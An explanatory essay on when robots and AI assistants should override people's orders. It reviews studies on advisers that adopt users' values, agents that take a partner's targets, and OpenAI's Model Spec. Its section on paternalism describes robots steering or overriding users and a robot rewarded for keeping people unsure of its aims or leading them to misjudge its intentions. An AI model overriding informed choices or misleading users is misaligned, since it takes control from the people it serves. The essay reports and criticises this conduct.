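Auto GCAS overrides pilots to keep them from flying into the ground, which they all want. Few robots can justify an override so easily. In the bottle experiment, for example, a person who switched to the robot's choice gained nothing by it. Before letting a robot insist on a "better" plan, its designer should be able to say what goal the plan serves better and who wants that goal.

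### Mistaken means and different ends

A person may order a worse plan because they are mistaken about how to reach their goal. For example, someone steering a robot arm towards a cup may not realise that the grasp is unstable. A robot that shifts the gripper helps them lift the cup without spilling it, which is what they want. Another person may know everything the robot knows and still choose differently because they weigh the goals differently. A user who tells the arm to move slowly past a child has accepted the delay, so a robot that speeds up because it is rewarded for saving time works against what they want.

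A robot's reward can score an order badly either because the person lacks information or because they have a different goal, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The designer can tell them apart by asking whether the person would change the order if they had the robot's information. If so, an override supports the person's goal; otherwise, it replaces that goal with the designer's.

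A task from the University of Michigan puts numbers on this. A soldier searches a series of sites for gunmen and can send an armoured robot in first, which is safer but slower. In the simulation reported in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, meeting a gunman unprotected costs 10 units of health, and sending the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. Each person gives health a weight *w* and time a weight 1 − *w*. If the probability of a threat is *d*, going in unprotected loses 10*wd* on average and using the armour loses 10(1 − *w*), so the armour is worth using when

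*d* > (1 − *w*)/*w*

Someone with *w* = 0.6 should use it when the probability of a threat is above 67%, and someone with *w* = 0.7 when that probability is above 43%.

Suppose a person with *w* = 0.6 thinks the probability is 30% and decides to go in unprotected, but the robot knows it is 80%. By the person's weights, going in unprotected loses 4.8 and the armour loses 4, so they would change their mind if they saw the robot's reading. Suppose instead that the same person correctly believes the probability is 50%. By their weights, going in unprotected loses 3 and the armour still loses 4. A robot with *w* = 0.7 calculates losses of 3.5 and 3, so it prefers the armour, but it has no facts that would change the person's mind. Overriding them would reduce the loss by 0.5 under the robot's weights and increase it by 1 under theirs.

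The simplest way to check whose goal the robot supports is to tell the person what the robot knows and let them decide. When there is no time for that, the robot has to predict their decision, and the best evidence is what they ordered in the past when they had the information. Designers can also check afterwards by explaining past overrides to users and counting how many they would have accepted. If most users stand by their original orders, the robot is probably maximising the wrong goal.

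The robot may also lack information that the person has. The wheelchair user who avoids cobblestones appears mistaken only because the robot's model leaves out the road surface. A designer should therefore also ask whether the robot would still override the person if it had the same information.

A person's goals can conflict over time. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, mention a rehabilitation robot that must balance a patient's tolerance for pain against their long-term health. A patient may want to stop halfway through an exercise, even knowing everything the robot knows, and be glad the next day that it urged them on. Asking what the patient would do with more information therefore doesn't settle which wish should count. The robot could ask the patient before the session how hard to push, and follow that answer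 until the patient revokes it.

General AI assistants face the same choice between an instruction and the purpose behind it. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, under the new version, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the document's examples, in which a model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should also check with people when it expects they might not endorse their request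 on reflection. This is close to the check above, except that the person answers the question. OpenAI had already defended following instructions in *our approach to the model spec*, arguing that if its models chose which orders to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

### An adviser that learns how people weigh risk

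The Michigan researchers also tested the search task with people. A drone scans each site and reports the probability of a threat, an adviser recommends for or against using the armoured robot, and the participant decides. They compared three advisers. The first assumes that the person shares its values. The second learns the person's values and uses them to predict what the person will do, but still bases its recommendations on its own values. The third learns the person's values and adopts them.

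The researchers call the last adviser the "adaptive learner", which is confusing because the robots in the table and bottle tasks are also called adaptive. Those robots change how long they insist but keep the same goal. They are much more like the adviser that learns the person's values but keeps its own.

Both learning advisers infer the weight a person puts on health from their decisions. The model assumes that people follow a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise use their own judgement. Someone who trusts the adviser may therefore accept an action they would not have chosen themselves, which makes a rejection far more informative than an acceptance. As an invented example, trust is 0.8, and a cautious person would choose the recommended action 90% of the time on their own, while a hurried person would choose it 10% of the time. The cautious person then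 accepts the recommendation 98% of the time and the hurried person 82%, so an acceptance is only weak evidence of which kind of person made it. A rejection is stronger evidence because the hurried person is nine times as likely to reject the recommendation.

In the first experiment, 12 engineering students completed a 40-site mission with each adviser (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*). On a trust questionnaire after each mission, the students scored the adviser that adopted their values significantly higher than either of the others. They also agreed with its recommendations significantly more often.

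Bhat and Shi then reported two larger experiments with the same three advisers. For 30 participants, the learning started from a good estimate of how people like them weigh health and time, based on data from an earlier study. For another 24, it started with no such information.

| | Assumes shared values | Learns values but keeps its own | Adopts the person's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 people)** | | | |
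| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the adviser (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the adviser (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
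| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the adviser had no starting estimate of a person's values, adopting those values significantly raised trust, agreement and the intention to rely on the adviser. It also lowered people's workload and frustration. Learning their values without adopting them hardly raised trust. With a good starting estimate, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adviser that adopted their values than on the one that assumed it shared them. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adapting adviser's small adjustments made it seem less predictable.

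An adviser that starts with a good estimate of what most people want may therefore gain little from learning about each person. But these participants were all students at one university, and most cared more about health than time. A single estimate would work less well for a more varied group.

Performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment, so the more trusted adviser did not detectably help people get more of what they wanted. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* plausibly suggests that this was because participants could see the drone's estimate and usually had enough information to decide alone. The performance score deserves more attention than the scores in the table and bottle experiments because it used each participant's own stated priorities. For example, someone who gave health a weight of 0.8 and finished with 60% of their health and 30% of their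 time left would score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54.

Agreement also rises partly because the robot learns what people would do anyway and then recommends it. People may trust such a robot more because it confirms their decisions, which is pleasant but not very useful if they are mistaken about the danger.

The evidence comes from fewer people than the list of papers suggests. The 24 participants in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* appear to be the same 24 as in Bhat and Shi's second experiment, since the results are identical. The 12 students may also be among them, because Bhat and colleagues were still collecting data when they reported the students' results.

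### Why shared values matter more when risk is high

The finding that alignment matters most at high risk comes from the simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. The simulated people judged each recommendation by how it turned out. Suppose the adviser weighs health and time equally, so it never has reason to recommend the armour, while the person gives health a weight of *w* = 0.7. If there is a threat, the person loses 7 by going in unprotected, instead of the 3 they would have lost by wearing the armour, and they count the advice as wrong. If there is no threat, they lose nothing and count it as right. The advice therefore looks wrong 30% of the time when 30% of sites hold a threat, and 70% of the time when 70% do, at which point trust collapses. The disagreement about values is the same in both cases, but the person seldom notices it when threats are rare.

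The experiment with people can't confirm this pattern because it used only one level of risk, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites. Testing the pattern would require at least one more group in a safer town.

In the simulation, a person's trust was also low in a robot with identical values. When both cared almost exclusively about health, the robot recommended the armour even at fairly safe sites. Usually no gunman appeared, so the armour seemed a waste of time and the simulated person lost trust in the robot. Trust is therefore a poor test of whose goal a robot supports, because it can be low when the goals match and, in a safe enough setting, high when they don't.

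### Partners that leave people room

The Michigan adviser never acts against the person, but Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied software agents that could. In their online game, a person and an AI agent collected points for the same team by intercepting moving targets. Each of the 287 participants played with two of five agents, once with up to five targets on the screen and once with up to 15, and then chose which agent they preferred.

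One agent, which the researchers called "Ignorant", planned the best route for itself, even if that meant taking a target the person had already clicked. It is the nearest thing in the game to a fixed robot. The "Omit" agent used the same planner but avoided the person's chosen target and any others on their path. If the person changed targets, the agent could take the old one again. The remaining three agents built on Omit by keeping to the other half of the screen, waiting before they acted, or going for the least valuable targets.

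| | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Ignorant over the other agent they played with | 20% | 23% |
| Chose Omit over the other agent they played with | 65% | 62% |
| Team score | Ignorant highest, Omit close behind | Omit slightly ahead of Ignorant, not significantly |

Considerate behavior thus did little or no harm to the team's performance. The gap between the person's score and the agent's score predicted which agent people chose, while neither score clearly did so alone. People preferred agents that scored about as much as they did, and they disliked scoring below the agent more than scoring above it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets the person was already pursuing. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want a partner that lets them contribute. However, everyone received the same $5 regardless of how well the team did,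 so choosing a weaker partner did not reduce their pay.

In the second experiment of *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 116 people cooked soup with an AI chef in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* and earned a bonus for each dish delivered. They played three rounds with each of three versions of the chef. With one, they could encourage or discourage two of its jobs, putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes. With another, they could see the settings but not change them, and with the third, the settings were hidden. They then chose a partner for a final round, and most chose the one they could control.

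People also rated the controllable chef as more effective and more enjoyable at the same score. Compared with seeing fixed settings, being able to change them raised the effectiveness rating about as much as serving one and a half extra dishes. It did not make the chef seem more predictable, apparently because seeing the settings was enough for that. When people felt the chef had departed from its settings, they rated it lower, especially if they had chosen the settings themselves. A robot that lets people state their preferences and then overrides them may therefore do more damage than one that never asks for them.

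In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner, even if it meant completing fewer dishes. But participants had tried the controls in only three rounds and may not have known which settings scored best. So it is again unclear whether people valued the settings themselves or chose them as a means to a higher score. Showing them the average score for each setting before the final choice could have separated the two explanations.

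### When people hand over control

Studies of factory-style work seem to show the opposite. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2014), people strongly preferred to give a robot more control over scheduling when it could produce more efficient schedules, according to the group's later summary in *Coordination of Human-Robot Teaming with Human Task Preferences* (Gombolay, Huang and Shah, 2015). They also thought more highly of the robot's intelligence and contribution when it was in charge of scheduling. The researchers had expected workers to do best with partial authority over who does which task, as a compromise between efficiency and satisfaction.

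The later experiment tested whether such a robot should consider people's preferences. Seventeen participants assembled Lego kits with a mobile robot, which could only fetch parts, and a human assistant, who could fetch or build. Most participants preferred building. The robot drew up one schedule that gave them mostly the work they liked, one that ignored their preferences, and one that gave them mostly the work they disliked.

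Participants said afterwards that they would rather work with a robot that followed their preferences than with one that didn't know them, and that they would least like to work with one that scheduled against them. Yet when the robot gave them work they liked, they felt more strongly that it failed to understand what they were trying to accomplish than when it gave them work they disliked (p = 0.048). This is probably because the assistant built faster than most of them. Participants assigned mostly to building had 373 seconds of work on average, while those assigned mostly to fetching had 448. Participants apparently disliked being idle as well as being given work they didn't want.

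This evidence is weak. The p-value is just under 0.05 for one of 21 questions, and the preference for an accommodating robot comes from hypothetical statements that participants rated at the end. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people care less about their preferences when following them slows the team, but they had deliberately kept the three schedules about equally long. They proposed a further experiment to vary preferences and team speed separately.

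Several differences may explain why people let a robot schedule their work but disliked the agent that took their targets. Scheduling is tedious, and workers who leave it to a robot still do the physical work in their own way. An agent that takes a target interferes with what the person is doing at that moment. A more efficient schedule also gives workers a reason to let the robot plan, whereas the Ignorant agent's best result was only slightly ahead of Omit's. Finally, workers still have a job to do after a robot schedules it, but they have less and less to do if their partner keeps reaching the targets first.

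Consent may matter as much as any of these. The workers chose to give the robot control, but nobody gave the game agent permission to take their targets. In Kroon's search task, trust fell after a robot reassigned another robot without asking the person in charge, even though this was also a scheduling decision. None of these experiments varied consent, the kind of decision, the benefit and the room to contribute separately, so their relative importance is a guess. A designer can still build in consent with little effort by having the robot offer to take over the planning and wait for the person to accept.

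### Whether steering people is paternalistic

A robot that steers people away from their stated preference can be criticized for *paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. The bottle robot's steering can't even be justified as being for the user's good, since the user had no reason to want the other bottle. A robot can also be criticized for manipulation if it changes someone's mind without giving them a fair chance to judge the decision.

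Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) report in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that people resist the authority of robots because they doubt its legitimacy and fear domination and the loss of autonomy. They also point out that the word "help" in Lee and See's definition of trust is ambiguous. A calculator helps an engineer mechanically, while a human helper understands what the engineer is trying to do and acts on it. People can trust a robot's competence without trusting its sincerity. Someone who agrees that the robot "HERB is trustworthy" may mean only that it is good at turning tables.

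Hiding the robot's aim makes it much harder to answer the charge of manipulation. HERB did not explain why it turned the table its own way or say that it would give in after a few steps. That silence may account for some of its influence, because most people who had seen it yield at the table held out against it in the hallway. Sagheb and colleagues rewarded their merging car for keeping people unsure of its aims, and the adviser in the reverse-psychology simulation recommended what it believed to be wrong. Bhat and colleagues avoid that last problem by assuming that distrustful people use their own judgement instead of doing the opposite of what they hear. They say this works only as long as the robot and the person have the same values.

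Defenders of the adaptive robot can reply that it yields to people who insist. Those who care most about their plan can keep it, and the others get a chance to discover a better one. The adaptive robot therefore gives people meaningfully more protection than a fixed robot does.

But it protects people only if the robot yields in time. The bottle robot would not turn back once its arm was within three steps of its preferred bottle. A larger reward for that bottle would have made it refuse to turn back from even further away. When an action can't be undone, such as pouring a drink into the wrong cup, yielding even one step afterward is too late.

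Insisting is also an unreliable sign of how much someone cares. The model rates anyone who switches quickly as highly adaptable, whether they were convinced, got tired, or thought the joystick was broken. For someone with limited use of their arms, each extra push may be an effort, so the people who most need an assistive arm could be the easiest to override. A person who switches after the first clash also never learns that the robot was about to give way.

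Worse, the person may not notice the disagreement, and so can't insist on their own choice. The bottle robot's penalty depends on where the user *thinks* the arm is heading. If the robot could make the user believe throughout that it was going for their bottle, it would incur no penalty for taking the other one. Designers could remove this incentive to mislead the user by penalising the disagreement itself, whether or not the user is likely to notice.

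A better remedy is for the robot to suggest the alternative, explain why, and say that the decision is the person's before pushing for its own plan: "If we turn the other way, my sensor will face the door. Shall we?" This would probably persuade fewer people than leaving them unsure of the robot's intentions. However, if someone hears the reason and still declines, their choice is informed, and persuading them by other means would not serve their goal.

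The check fits decisions that mainly affect the person giving the order. Suppose a worker tells the robot to leave a pallet where it will save a walk, knowing that it will block an emergency exit. The worker isn't mistaken about how to get what they want, but the robot should still refuse because other people need the exit. Refusing isn't paternalistic, since it protects those people rather than the worker. The designer should justify the refusal by other people's safety, not by claiming that it is what the worker really wanted.
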